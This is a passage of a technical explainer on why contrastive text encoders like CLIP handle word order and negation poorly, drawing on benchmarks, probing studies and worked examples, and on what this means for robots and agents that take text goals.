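# Word Order and Negation in Contrastive Text Encoders Used to Give Robots and Agents Their Goals

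## How contrastive text encoders turn instructions into goals

Many robots and software agents take their goals as text, such as "put the red block in the bowl", and have to turn that text into numbers before they can act on it. For this step, engineers often reuse a contrastive text encoder, a neural network that maps a text to a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called the text's embedding. The encoder has learned from pairs that belong together, such as an image and its caption or two sentences of similar meaning. Training moves the vectors of a matching pair close together and moves mismatched vectors apart. Inside an agent, the component that produces the embedding is called the goal encoder, and the policy is the function that maps the agent's observations and goal to actions.

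The best-known encoder of this kind is part of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its embeddings easily separate "red block" from "blue block". They do much worse with negated instructions such as "not the mug", and with relational instructions such as "the cup left of the bowl", where swapping two words changes the target. When a robot picks up the mug it was told to avoid, there are at least three possible causes, which look the same from the outside but need different fixes. The embedding may not encode the "not", the software may read the embedding in a way that misses it, or the policy may not have been trained on negated instructions.

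### CLIP's two encoders and the contrastive loss

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, describes training the model on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One encoder processes the images and another the texts. Both output vectors of the same length, so an image and a text can be compared directly. The text encoder processes the whole caption but outputs only a single vector.

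The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

In each training step CLIP receives a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions and computes the cosine similarity $S_{jk}$ between every image $j$ and every caption $k$. The task is to work out which caption goes with which image. The contrastive loss measures how badly the encoders do at it:

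$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{S_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{S_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $j$, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption $j$. CLIP learns the temperature $\tau$ along with its other parameters. The smaller $\tau$ is, the more a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities.

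Take a batch of three pairs, with invented similarities and $\tau = 0.1$:

| | "a dog chasing a cat" | "a red mug on a table" | "two boats in a harbour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the chase | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the mug | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Photo of the boats | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

For the photo of the chase, dividing the similarities by the temperature gives 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the right caption gets a probability of 403.4/413.5, or 0.976. The negative logarithm of that probability is 0.025. Every row and column of the table holds the same three numbers, so the loss for the whole batch is also 0.025. With a loss this close to zero, the encoders have almost nothing left to learn from these three pairs.

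Real batches are far larger, usually tens of thousands of samples for CLIP-style training, according to *LeVLJEPA* (2026). The softmax (the fraction in the formula) treats every other sample in the batch as a wrong answer. SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP that some robots use, replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-caption pair, but it still takes its wrong answers from the batch.

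### Why the loss gives little reason to encode word order or "not"

In the worked batch, the text encoder did not need to represent who was chasing whom. The words "dog" and "cat" were enough to identify the caption, because no other caption contained them.

If we add a fourth caption, "a cat chasing a dog", as another wrong answer for the first photo, an encoder that ignores word order gives it the same vector as the true caption, and so the same similarity of 0.6. The probability of the right answer drops to 403.4/817.0, or 0.49, and that photo's term in the loss rises from 0.025 to 0.71. As long as the two captions share a vector, the term cannot fall below the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, however well the encoder tells dogs from mugs. Reducing it further requires the encoder to represent word order, which the first three captions did not.

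In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argue that a model can get a low loss on large web datasets through bag-of-words behaviour, which treats a sentence as an unordered set of words. This works because the datasets cover a very wide range of subjects and contain few images whose captions use similar words to describe different things. To check that word order was unnecessary, they shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image-search test sets, COCO and Flickr30k, and most models lost only a little accuracy at matching captions and images. Much the same happened when they cut the images into strips or tiles and shuffled those.

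That experiment tested finished models, so it bears on training only by analogy, but the analogy is close because the contrastive loss is itself a matching task. *A Fistful of Words* (2021) had already run a more direct test by training models on scrambled text. It shuffled the captions, removed the most frequent words and kept at most four of the remaining words. Models trained on these captions classified ImageNet photographs about as well as models trained on intact ones, with 30.1% accuracy against 29.5% in one comparison.

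Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with hard negatives, which are wrong answers built to be difficult. They added captions with swapped nouns, adjectives or verb phrases to each batch, as well as images that closely resembled the originals. Accuracy on tests of word order rose sharply, with no substantial loss on ordinary tasks. Some of the swapped captions were absurd (a horse "drinking the grass"), so part of the gain may have come from learning to give lower scores to implausible sentences. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the architecture cannot represent order.

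In *Concrete Jungle*, Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026) still attribute weak handling of word order and attribute binding (linking each attribute to the right object) to a scarcity of training samples that force subtle distinctions. They add that models learn more from hard negatives that swap a concrete term, because the swap changes the picture more. If they are right, models probably learn less from changes to "not", since it names nothing visible.

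"Not" is also hard to learn because captions rarely use it. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted negation terms in LAION-400M, a web dataset behind public versions of CLIP such as OpenCLIP. They found them in 2.91 million of 414 million captions, or 0.70%. Many of those captions can't teach a model what negation means in an image. For example, in a caption about not failing at cooking ribs and another about changing a car battery without losing the settings, "not" and "without" don't correspond to anything in the photograph. People seldom mention what is missing from an image when they caption it. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) likewise traces the weakness to a lack of explicit negation in the training data. The count by Park and colleagues applies to OpenAI's own CLIP only so far as OpenAI's web data resemble LAION's, but there is no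 obvious reason why captions elsewhere on the web would mention absent objects more often.

### Encoders trained on pairs of sentences

Robot policies also use encoders trained without images. This line of encoders starts with *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). BERT, the language model it builds on, had to process two sentences together to compare them, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours. Sentence-BERT instead averages BERT's outputs into one vector per sentence, which cuts the same search to about five seconds.

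Reimers and Gurevych trained the original Sentence-BERT mainly on a million sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Instead of using the loss above, they trained it with a small classifier to predict each pair's label from the two sentence vectors and their difference. Training on contradiction labels encourages an encoder to represent "not" to some degree, since adding the word is an easy way to contradict a sentence.

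Its successors moved to in-batch contrast. *SimCSE* (2021) applies the contrastive loss with sentences on both sides. So does the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which appears repeatedly in robotics. Its model card, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, describes computing the cosine similarity of every possible sentence pair in a batch of 1,024 and applying cross-entropy against the true pairs. This family of models was trained on more than a billion pairs, according to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*. The incentive argument still applies, because a sentence's true partner competes with about a thousand others, and if those are mostly about something else, shared vocabulary is enough to identify the partner.

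### Four ways an embedding becomes a goal

Engineers have found several uses for the finished vector, and they differ in how much of it they can exploit.

One way to turn an instruction into a goal is to match the text against regions of an image or scene and act on the best match. In *Distilled Feature Fields Enable Few-Shot Language-Guided Manipulation*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2023) have a robot photograph a tabletop from many angles and build a 3D model in which every point carries CLIP image features. CLIP's text encoder embeds a request such as "bowl", and the system uses the cosine similarity between the request and the points to guide the gripper towards the right object. To rule out distractors, the system takes separate negative texts and discards any point closer to one of them than to the request. The program therefore handles the exclusion, and the encoder doesn't have to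 process a sentence containing "not".

Another method is to reward the agent when its behaviour matches the text. This uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, study systems that embed the agent's recent trajectory and the instruction in the same space and use their cosine similarity as the reward.

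Robot imitation learning systems most often feed the vector to a policy as an additional input. The encoder's weights stay frozen while the policy learns from demonstrations how to use the vector. *CLIPORT* (2021) passes CLIP's 1,024-number sentence vector through learned layers, copies the result across the image grid and multiplies it with the visual features. *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Mees, Hermann and Burgard, 2022) uses a 384-number vector from a relative of Sentence-BERT, and *EL3DD* (2025) concatenates a CLIP vector and a Sentence-BERT vector.

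The practice is still current. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) passes a frozen CLIP vector through a small learned network to its policy, and *TLC-DiT* (2026) also keeps CLIP's text encoder frozen. *PredVLA* (2026) and *JEPA Dots* (2026) both use all-MiniLM-L6-v2. *PredVLA* holds the instruction vector constant for the whole episode, and *JEPA Dots* caches the vectors for its 40 tasks. Some designs do not reduce the sentence to a single vector. For example, the smallest policy in *MolmoB0T* (2026) receives the SigLIP text encoder's output as a sequence of vectors, one per word piece, which can preserve more information about word order.

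Finally, a text vector can stand in for an image vector. In *ZSON*, Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) train an agent to navigate to the spot where a photograph was taken, using CLIP's embedding of the photograph as the goal. At test time, they replace it with CLIP's embedding of a word such as "sofa", although the agent has never had a text goal before. The method assumes that CLIP gives a text and a picture of the same thing vectors with high cosine similarity.

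### What each use can read from the vector

A made-up encoder makes the difference easy to see. It is an illustration, far simpler than CLIP. Each word has its own axis at right angles to all the others, and a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. "Mug" and "bowl" have weight 1. "Not" has weight 0.2, because training gave it little to do. On the axes (mug, not, bowl), "mug" is then (1, 0, 0) and "not mug" is (1, 0.2, 0), and their cosine similarity is

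$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+0.2^2}}\approx 0.98$$

Suppose a robot looks at a table with a mug, whose image vector is (1, 0, 0), and a bowl, whose image vector is (0, 0, 1). For the instruction "not mug", the mug scores 0.98 and the bowl scores 0. A robot that chooses the best match reaches for the mug. An agent whose reward is similarity to the instruction receives 0.98 for approaching the object it should avoid. In both cases, the instruction affects action only through cosine similarity, which cannot give the "not" axis more weight. Since neither image vector extends along that axis, the word "not" cannot make the bowl the better match.

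A learned policy can give each axis any weight. If its first layer multiplies the "not" coordinate by ten, the two instructions become (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.45, and later layers can map them to quite different actions. In principle, such a policy can use any information in the vector, however faint, but it will learn to use the negation only if its demonstrations include negated instructions that call for different actions.

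When text is substituted for images, the policy receiving it has learned only from image vectors. In the toy encoder, the "not" coordinate is zero for every photograph, so training never adjusts the weights that apply to it. When a text makes that coordinate nonzero, the policy's response to it depends on the arbitrary initial values of those weights.

Word order is a harder case. This encoder adds up the same words for "A left of B" and "B left of A", so it gives both phrases the same vector, with a cosine similarity of 1. No training could teach a policy to separate them, because it receives the same input for both. CLIP's actual text encoder is a transformer that receives the position of each word, so it can give the two phrases different vectors. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that a linear probe,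 a simple classifier trained on the frozen vectors, could recover from the text vector alone which colour belonged to which object. Matching images with captions by cosine similarity, however, did little better than guessing.

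## Swapped and shuffled captions: what CLIP's text embedding keeps

The claim that CLIP treats a sentence as a bag of words is based on tests that match captions with images. A model can fail such a test because the text vector has lost the word order, because the image vector has lost the layout of the scene, or because cosine similarity misses information that both vectors contain. Only the first of these problems affects a robot policy that receives just the text vector.

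### The tests behind the bag-of-words claim

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, put together 400 test items by hand. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a bird eats a snake" and "a snake eats a bird". An item counts towards the text score if the model picks the right caption for both images, and towards the image score if it picks the right image for both captions. The group score requires both. Random guessing gives 25%, 25% and 16.7%. (The last figure is one in six because an item passes only if the two correct pairings get the two highest of the four similarities.)

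CLIP scored 30.8%, 10.5% and 8.0%, while crowdworkers scored 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5%. CLIP's image score of 10.5% is far below the 25% expected from random guessing. This can happen when two captions have nearly the same vector, because whichever image scores higher for one caption also scores higher for the other, and the item fails.

*Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) pointed out, however, that some Winoground items also require common sense or the recognition of unusual images, not just sensitivity to word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built a larger and narrower benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases. In one part, the model chooses between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In another, the wrong caption swaps two objects' attributes. CLIP got 63% right on the first and 62% on the second,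 where guessing gives 50%. In a third part, the model chooses between the original caption and four scrambled versions. CLIP picked the original 46% of the time for COCO captions and 59% for Flickr30k captions, well above the 20% that guessing would give, so it was somewhat sensitive to word order.

NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on swapped captions, scored 81% on relations, 71% on attributes, and 86% and 91% on the two scrambling tests.

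Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that implausible or ungrammatical wrong captions can inflate benchmark scores. They tested two models that rate captions without using the image, one for plausibility and the other for grammar. On 9 of 10 tasks from existing benchmarks, these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

For their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write wrong captions that read naturally, checked them by hand, and then dropped items until the blind models did no better than guessing. Compared with fine-tuning CLIP on ordinary captions, fine-tuning it on swapped captions raised accuracy on swapped test captions from 68.8% to 94.5% when the wrong captions were old-style, but only from 70.8% to 76.2% on SugarCrepe. CLIP models still did poorly on SugarCrepe when the wrong caption exchanged two objects. The best of the 17 tested chose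 correctly 67.5% of the time, compared with 99% for humans.

### What a linear probe finds in the text vector

All these scores depend on both the image vector and the text vector. To separate the two, Koishigarina and colleagues used artificial scenes with two coloured objects, where they could control every combination. Their CLEVR scenes show cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, with captions such as "blue cylinder and red cube". PUG:SPAR shows pairs of animals, but the animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured, and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured. They made PUG:SPARE, with 12 animals and eight colours, to remove this link between colour and position, which a model could exploit.

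They first repeated the usual test, in which CLIP has to match an image with either its caption or the same caption with the colours exchanged. Then they dropped the images and trained linear probes on the frozen text vectors. Each object has its own probe. For the cube, the probe computes one score per colour from the text vector $t$ and picks the highest:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a}\,(w_{a}\cdot t+b_{a})$$

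Training changes only the weights $w_a$ and $b_a$. If the probe gives the right colour for captions outside its training set, the vector must encode which colour belongs to which object in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

| | CLEVR | PUG:SPAR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an image with the right or the swapped caption (chance 0.50) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the text vector | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
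| Probe on the image vector | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The test set used 19 of CLEVR's 192 possible two-object combinations, none of which appeared in training, so the probes could not simply memorise captions. A probe tested on "brown cube and red cylinder" would still have been trained on other captions with brown cubes, such as "brown cube and blue sphere".

The text probe's accuracy of 1.00 is far above the roughly 0.56 that a probe could reach from a true bag-of-words vector. Such a vector would still preserve which two colours appear in the caption, so a probe could guess between them, and it would always be right when the two CLEVR objects share a colour, which happens one time in eight. This is a stricter baseline than the 0.12 expected from guessing among all eight colours.

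Koishigarina and colleagues also built a bag-of-words control. They reset CLIP's encoders to random weights and trained them to report which colours occur, without linking them to objects. Probes on the resulting vectors reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. The text figure is surprisingly high, since a real bag of words allows only 0.56, probably because nothing in this training forces the encoder to discard the word positions it receives. The control is therefore weaker evidence than intended about what CLIP learned from its captions. Some of the binding in CLIP's text vector may be a by-product of the architecture, though its origin makes no difference to a policy that reads the vector.

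As the number of objects in the scene rose from two to ten, the text probes' accuracy stayed above 0.8, while the image probes' accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6. Every caption in these tests had the same simple form, a list of coloured shapes joined by "and".

### A linear map that lets the image use the binding

If both vectors hold the binding, why does comparing them fail? A made-up example with three coordinates shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate stand for the words or things present. The text encoder marks the binding on the second coordinate and the image encoder on the third:

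- "red cube and blue sphere": (1, 0.3, 0)
- "blue cube and red sphere": (1, −0.3, 0)
- image of a red cube and a blue sphere: (1, 0, 0.3)

The image has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with both captions. Multiplying the text vectors by a matrix that moves the second coordinate to the third raises the similarity with the correct caption to 1.00 and lowers the similarity with the incorrect one to 0.83.

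The trained probes' weights suggest that something similar happens in CLIP. The cosine similarity between the image and text probes' weights was only 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE, so the two encoders represent the binding along quite different directions.

LABCLIP, the remedy that Koishigarina and colleagues propose, is a single matrix $A$ applied to the text vector before the comparison:

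$$s(\text{image},\text{text})=\langle f_{\text{image}},\,A f_{\text{text}}\rangle$$

They kept CLIP frozen and trained only $A$, starting from the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Training used the contrastive loss on batches that included swapped captions. On held-out combinations, matching accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.95 on CLEVR and from 0.50 to 0.94 on PUG:SPARE. The probe weights also became more closely aligned, with similarities of 0.75 and 0.65. A matrix cannot add information that the text vector lacks, so this is good evidence that the vector already contained the binding.

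Gains on photographs were smaller and are harder to interpret. With $A$ trained on COCO captions, accuracy on ARO's relations rose from 0.63 to 0.82, but some of that gain may come from ARO's plausibility loophole, because the shuffled training captions were often absurd. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Training the same matrix without swapped captions already gave 0.69, probably because SugarCrepe also draws on COCO. Only about five points of the gain clearly depend on the swaps.

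The version without swapped captions also supports the argument that the contrastive loss teaches binding only when similar captions share a batch. On CLEVR it matched the full method, at 0.95. CLEVR has only 192 combinations, so captions that share most of their words are certain to appear in the same batch. On COCO, where such captions seldom share a batch, it left accuracy on ARO's relations at 0.59.

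In a stricter split from earlier work, where some pairs such as "brown cube" never occur in training, LABCLIP scored only 1.29% and a fully fine-tuned CLIP scored 0.25%. The matrix also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (classifying photographs by comparing them with class names) from 0.56 to 0.46 when it was trained on COCO.

Learning which colour goes with which object does not help with "left of" either. The score stayed at 0.31 on What'sUp, a benchmark of spatial relations between two objects. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on half of What'sUp, the score on the other half reached 0.54. Some spatial information is therefore available to a linear map, but we can't tell from this test whether the rest is missing from the text vector or the image vector, because they ran no text-only probe for spatial relations. The near-perfect scores for colours are encouraging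 for instructions such as "the cup left of the bowl", but they are not direct evidence.

### Rebuilding the whole caption from the vector

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) report less favourable results in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*. They also left out the images, but tried to recover the whole caption instead of just a colour. Using about three million web captions, they trained a decoder based on the language model T5 to reconstruct each caption from its frozen text vector. They then tested it on 18,100 short descriptions with randomly chosen nouns, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", which it could not guess from its training, and counted only exact reconstructions as correct.

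The smaller CLIP model they tested, ViT-B/32, allowed exact reconstruction of 13.2% of the descriptions on average, and the larger ViT-L/14 of 28.5%. A member of the Sentence-BERT family did better, at 41.6%. The type of description mattered a great deal:

| Form of the description | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| "a cat and a dog" | 48.4% | 56.0% |
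| "a cat chasing a dog" | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| "an orange cat and a brown dog" | 23.6% | 32.8% |
| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 17.8% | 44.8% |

Across the four CLIP-type encoders, the average was 34% for descriptions in which word order mattered little and 15.8% for those in which it mattered more. Mistakes of this kind also occurred with Sentence-BERT, where the decoder turned the vector for "a dentist after examining an ape" into "an ape after examining a dentist".

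The fourth row of the table seems to contradict the probe results, but the two methods set very different tasks. Koishigarina and colleagues used the same ViT-L/14 encoder and captions of nearly the same form, such as "red zebra and blue lion", and their text probes were almost never wrong. Each probe is assigned to one animal, chooses among at most eight colours, and is trained on captions built exactly like the test captions. The decoder is trained on web captions of all kinds and has to produce every word from an open vocabulary. It fails on half of the descriptions like "a cat and a dog", which contain no attribute to misplace.

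Exact match also counts errors unrelated to lost information. For single nouns like "a cat", ViT-L/14 scored 33.0%, lower than for "an orange cat", because the decoder tended to add details, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". Kamath and colleagues note that T5 may favour the more familiar order of two nouns, and that a linear probe might reveal more information. The percentages are therefore better for comparing descriptions and encoders than for measuring how much information a vector contains.

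To check the method, they fine-tuned a T5 encoder to compress each caption into a single vector that the decoder could turn back into text. The decoder rebuilt 92.9% of the captions. One vector can therefore hold these sentences, and CLIP's low scores come from how it encodes them. The check does not show that the decoder could recover all the information in a vector that wasn't designed for it.

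The comparison between encoders is more reliable. NegCLIP has the same architecture as the smaller CLIP but scored 28.6%, more than twice as high, so training on swapped captions changed the text vector itself. The gain was 16.3 points where word order matters and 12.8 points where it does not, which suggests that much of the benefit was general. A larger encoder helped far less with spatial relations (4 points) than with other descriptions (20.7 points).

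Kamath and colleagues then checked whether poor reconstruction goes with poor matching. They collected 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ by one word, such as "left" and "right". When the decoder failed on either caption of a pair, ViT-L/14 failed the image score 96% of the time. When the decoder rebuilt both captions, ViT-L/14 still failed 59% of the time. They conclude that matching requires a text vector from which the caption can be reconstructed, but that such a vector is not enough. The colour results fit the second half of that conclusion well but complicate the first, since a matrix can make matching work on captions of a kind that the decoder usually gets wrong.

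A policy trained on a few dozen objects and one sentence pattern is much like the linear probe. A policy that has to follow freely worded instructions about unfamiliar objects is more like the decoder, so there is more reason to give it an encoder whose embeddings can be turned back into whole sentences.

### Sums of words and sensitivity to small edits

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested how closely an encoder's vector for a phrase matches the sum of the vectors for its words. For 5,000 pairs of words, they compared the vector of a prompt such as "a photo of a bird, swamp" with the sum of the vectors for "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a swamp". The cosine similarity was 0.87 to 0.91 for CLIP and 0.85 to 0.93 for SigLIP 2, a newer, related model. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, scored 0.99, and BERT scored 0.79.

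Zaazou and Thomas read this as near-bag-of-words behaviour, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they look. CLIP's vectors for two different words are already similar to each other, partly because the prompts share most of their text. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, each has a similarity with their sum of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

For ViT-L/14, the average $c$ was 0.65, which gives 0.91. "A photo of a bird" alone is therefore slightly closer to the sum than the two-word phrase is (0.91 against 0.87). The same calculation for Word2Vec, whose word vectors are almost unrelated, gives only 0.72, so its 0.99 does indicate addition.

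A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the sum can still encode binding. Its component at right angles to the sum is 0.44 times as long as the whole vector, and a probe can read it. The word pairs in this test also expressed no relation that could be lost, since "bird, swamp" and "swamp, bird" describe much the same photograph.

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, edited 190 video-search queries to see how the ranking of about a million video frames changed. Reducing a query to its nouns or keywords changed the ranking more than shuffling the words did. This is consistent with bag-of-words behaviour, but they shuffled only the extracted words, whose order carries little meaning anyway, not full sentences.

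Their more useful result concerns edits that should make no difference. They define brittleness by comparing how much the ranking changes with how far the query's vector moves, and it was highest for trivial edits such as changes of punctuation or letter case. An added full stop barely moves the vector, yet it reorders the results far more than such a small move would suggest. An encoder that uses a large language model for its text side was steadier, though not immune. A system that picks the best match by cosine similarity can therefore change its choice when the wording changes but the request does not. Different vectors for two instructions are also, by themselves, poor evidence that the encoder represents their difference in meaning.

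### Whether newer encoders do better on word order

Newer encoders do react to order, though not always usefully. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) swapped the first two sentences of long image descriptions, which barely changes the content. All four models tested became worse at finding the right description for an image. SigLIP 2 dropped most, by 8.5%, so it depends more on sentence position than the older models do. Sensitivity to sentence position is a different ability from telling "A left of B" from "B left of A".

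Fine-tuning continues to raise scores on the established tests. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 21.9% on ARO's order tests and 14.4% on its relation tests, and also reports improvements for SigLIP. The average gain is 8.3% on SugarCrepe, where a model can no longer find the right caption by ruling out implausible ones. NegCLIP also gained more on ARO than on SugarCrepe.

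In *CompoSET*, the most controlled test so far, Delisle and Perona (2026) found that all 22 models they tested, each with separate image and text encoders like CLIP's, scored at or below chance. They argue that the two images of a pair in earlier benchmarks differ so much, with 97% of the pixels changing on average, that a model may match them correctly for reasons unrelated to the caption's structure. They therefore generated 1,776 pairs in which a single edit separates the images, such as a tin changing from red to blue, and only 8% of the pixels change.

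This result is weaker evidence about word order than the headline suggests. Only 350 of the 1,776 edits swap something between two objects; most change a single property and the matching word in the caption. Nearly identical images are also hard for the image encoder to tell apart, whatever the text vector contains. Winoground had already hinted at this, since CLIP's text score fell from 30.8% to 8.7% on the few items whose photographs came from the same series. CompoSET shows that current encoders cannot reliably match small differences across text and image, but the image encoder may often be the cause.

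Changing the comparison can help more than changing the encoder. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) left CLIP unchanged but matched image regions with caption segments, instead of comparing a single vector for the image with a single vector for the caption. On a test of colours, the group score rose from 2.0% to as much as 75.6%, where chance is 16.7%. For size, material and quantity, it stayed below chance, at 12.9% or less. The colour result does not require the full caption's vector to record which colour belongs to which object, because the program that splits the caption already keeps them together in segments such as "red cube".

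## Negated captions: how CLIP treats "no" and "not"

CLIP tends to match the caption "a kitchen with no toaster" with kitchens that contain toasters. Researchers call this affirmation bias, the tendency to treat "no toaster" much like "toaster". This is a separate problem from ignoring word order, because an encoder that ignores word order cannot distinguish "a dog chasing a cat" from "a cat chasing a dog" but could still detect the word "no".

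### How NegBench tests negation

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues measured the bias with NegBench, the benchmark they built for *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. NegBench has two kinds of task and about 79,000 examples drawn from photographs, videos and chest X-rays.

In the retrieval task, the model searches a collection for the image that fits a description. Each description combines an existing caption with a sentence such as "There is no fork in the image", which names an object that is missing from the scene but often appears in similar ones. A language model then rewords the result. One COCO query describes people making pies at a table, someone standing by a wall of pots and pans, and no fork. The score is recall@5, the share of queries for which the labelled image is among the five closest matches.

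In the multiple-choice task, the model chooses between four captions for one image. For a photograph that shows a person but no fork, the options are:

- a person and no fork (correct)
- a fork and no person
- a fork
- no person

The correct caption can be affirmative, negative or, as here, a hybrid of the two.

CLIP's recall@5 on COCO falls by 6.8 points, from 54.8% to 48.0%, when the captions include a negation. Two public versions of CLIP trained on other web data lose 7.6 and 7.7 points. These losses are small, probably because the rest of the caption is usually enough to identify the image. On pairs of synthetic images that differ by one object, NegCLIP (the version fine-tuned on swapped captions) loses 23.0 points.

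In the multiple-choice task, OpenAI's CLIP has the best score among the CLIP models, 39% on COCO, where guessing gives 25%. Larger versions of CLIP and the newer models SigLIP and AIMV2 do no better. The paper's appendix, however, lists OpenAI's CLIP at only 16.3% on COCO, without explaining the difference, and the largest CLIP model there beats the smallest on photographs but not on synthetic images. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) measured OpenAI's CLIP again and got 69.1% on affirmative, 39.3% on hybrid and 6.8% on negative COCO questions. These results fit an overall score of 39% far better than one of 16%.

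LLaVA, a chatbot that can process images, does much better on the same questions. It uses CLIP's image encoder but processes the captions with a large language model. The image encoder therefore extracts enough information to answer many of these questions, so CLIP's errors must come largely from its text encoder or from how it compares images with captions.

### Why CLIP scores 3% where guessing gives 25%

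On VOC2007, a set of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object, CLIP picks the right caption 82% of the time when it is affirmative and 3% of the time when it is negative. A model that guessed would get 25% of the negative questions right, so something must draw CLIP towards the wrong answers. One of the VOC2007 questions shows how this happens. The photograph contains a motorbike but no person:

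| Caption | True? | Objects it names | Which of them are in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no person | Yes | person | none |
| There is a person but no motorbike | No | person, motorbike | motorbike |
| There is a person | No | person | none |
| There is no motorbike | No | motorbike | motorbike |

CLIP learned to match the objects named in a caption with the objects in an image. If an image shows a motorbike but no person, this matching favors the false caption "there is no motorbike" over the true one, which names only a person. Every negative question has this structure, because a true negative caption always names something absent. Most of the CLIP models do too often choose captions that deny an object in plain view.

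The 82% on affirmative questions suggests that CLIP does not ignore "no" completely. If the options follow the same pattern, they include both "there is a motorbike" and "there is no motorbike", and a model that ignored "no" could not choose between them. CLIP seems to score a caption slightly lower for containing "no", whatever the word applies to. That helps with affirmative questions but does not make "no person" a better match than "no motorbike".

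Park and colleagues found a similarly weak effect on portraits from the CelebA dataset. For each of 40 attributes, CLIP chose between two captions, such as a person wearing glasses and a person not wearing glasses. The average accuracy was 60.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What the plots of caption embeddings show

Alhamoud and colleagues also embedded 24 affirmative and 24 negative captions for each of several objects. They plotted the text vectors using principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions along which the vectors vary most. The affirmative and negative captions overlapped for CLIP and NegCLIP.

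ConCLIP, an earlier version of CLIP fine-tuned for negation, separated negative captions from affirmative ones but put all the negative captions in nearly the same place, so "no dog" and "no car" became hard to tell apart. A text-only Sentence-BERT encoder separated the object from negation most cleanly, with one axis for each. This is encouraging for robots that use encoders from that family, although the captions were short and followed simple templates.

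CLIP's vectors may still distinguish captions that overlap in such a plot. The plot shows only the directions of greatest variation, and the captions can differ consistently along a direction with less variation.

### How rare negation is in training captions

The usual explanation for affirmation bias is that CLIP saw too few useful negations in training. Park and colleagues found negation terms in 0.70% of captions in LAION-400M, and the shares were similar in two larger datasets, DataComp-1B (0.75%) and LAION-2B (0.93%).

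Fine-tuning experiments can test whether scarcity causes the bias, which a count alone cannot show. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on CC12M, a set of about ten million images. CLIP's multiple-choice score on COCO fell from 39.2% to 34.7% with the original captions but rose to 47.3% with captions that also mentioned missing objects. The images were the same, so the captions must account for the difference.

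Scarcity is probably not the whole explanation, though, because CLIP still got more than half of the questions wrong after training with some 30 million negated captions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Know-Thy-Not* that such training can at best stop the excluded object from affecting how well a caption scores against an image. To handle "a cat without a dog" correctly, CLIP would have to give a lower score when a dog is present.

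### Tracing "no" through the text encoder

Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, examined what happens to negation words inside CLIP. They used a part of the VALSE benchmark where the model must choose between captions such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP chooses correctly 68.6% of the time.

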